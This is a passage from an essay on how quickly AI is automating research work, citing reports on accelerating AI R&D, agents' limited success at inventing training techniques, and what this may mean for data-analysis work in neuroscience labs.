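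This is office work and involves no animal care, so it resembles a quantitative neuroscientist's job much more than an experimenter's. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho tested AI on his own tasks. It failed them all, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. If he is right, the middle of Harris's three options could be roughly correct for people who analyse data for a living.

A general acceleration is easiest to see in AI research, because most of its experiments are programs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November report by METR on research at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help.) METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and attributed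 most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

If this continues, forecasts based on the old pace, including those for robots, will underestimate the speed of progress. But agents in the same field can still be far from able to do a whole project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper the agents had never seen. The best result achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. The same generation of models had beaten experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal, where people supplied the problem and the scoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November, notes that people still set research priorities and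 judge which results to pursue, and calls the future speed of automation uncertain.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks the newest models are close to matching most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but he adds that most jobs also include much other work. Automation may therefore reach laboratories one task at a time, as it did at Epoch. Epoch dropped simple chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A neuroscientist could hand over the charts this year and the data cleaning next year, and still have to look after the mice in person.
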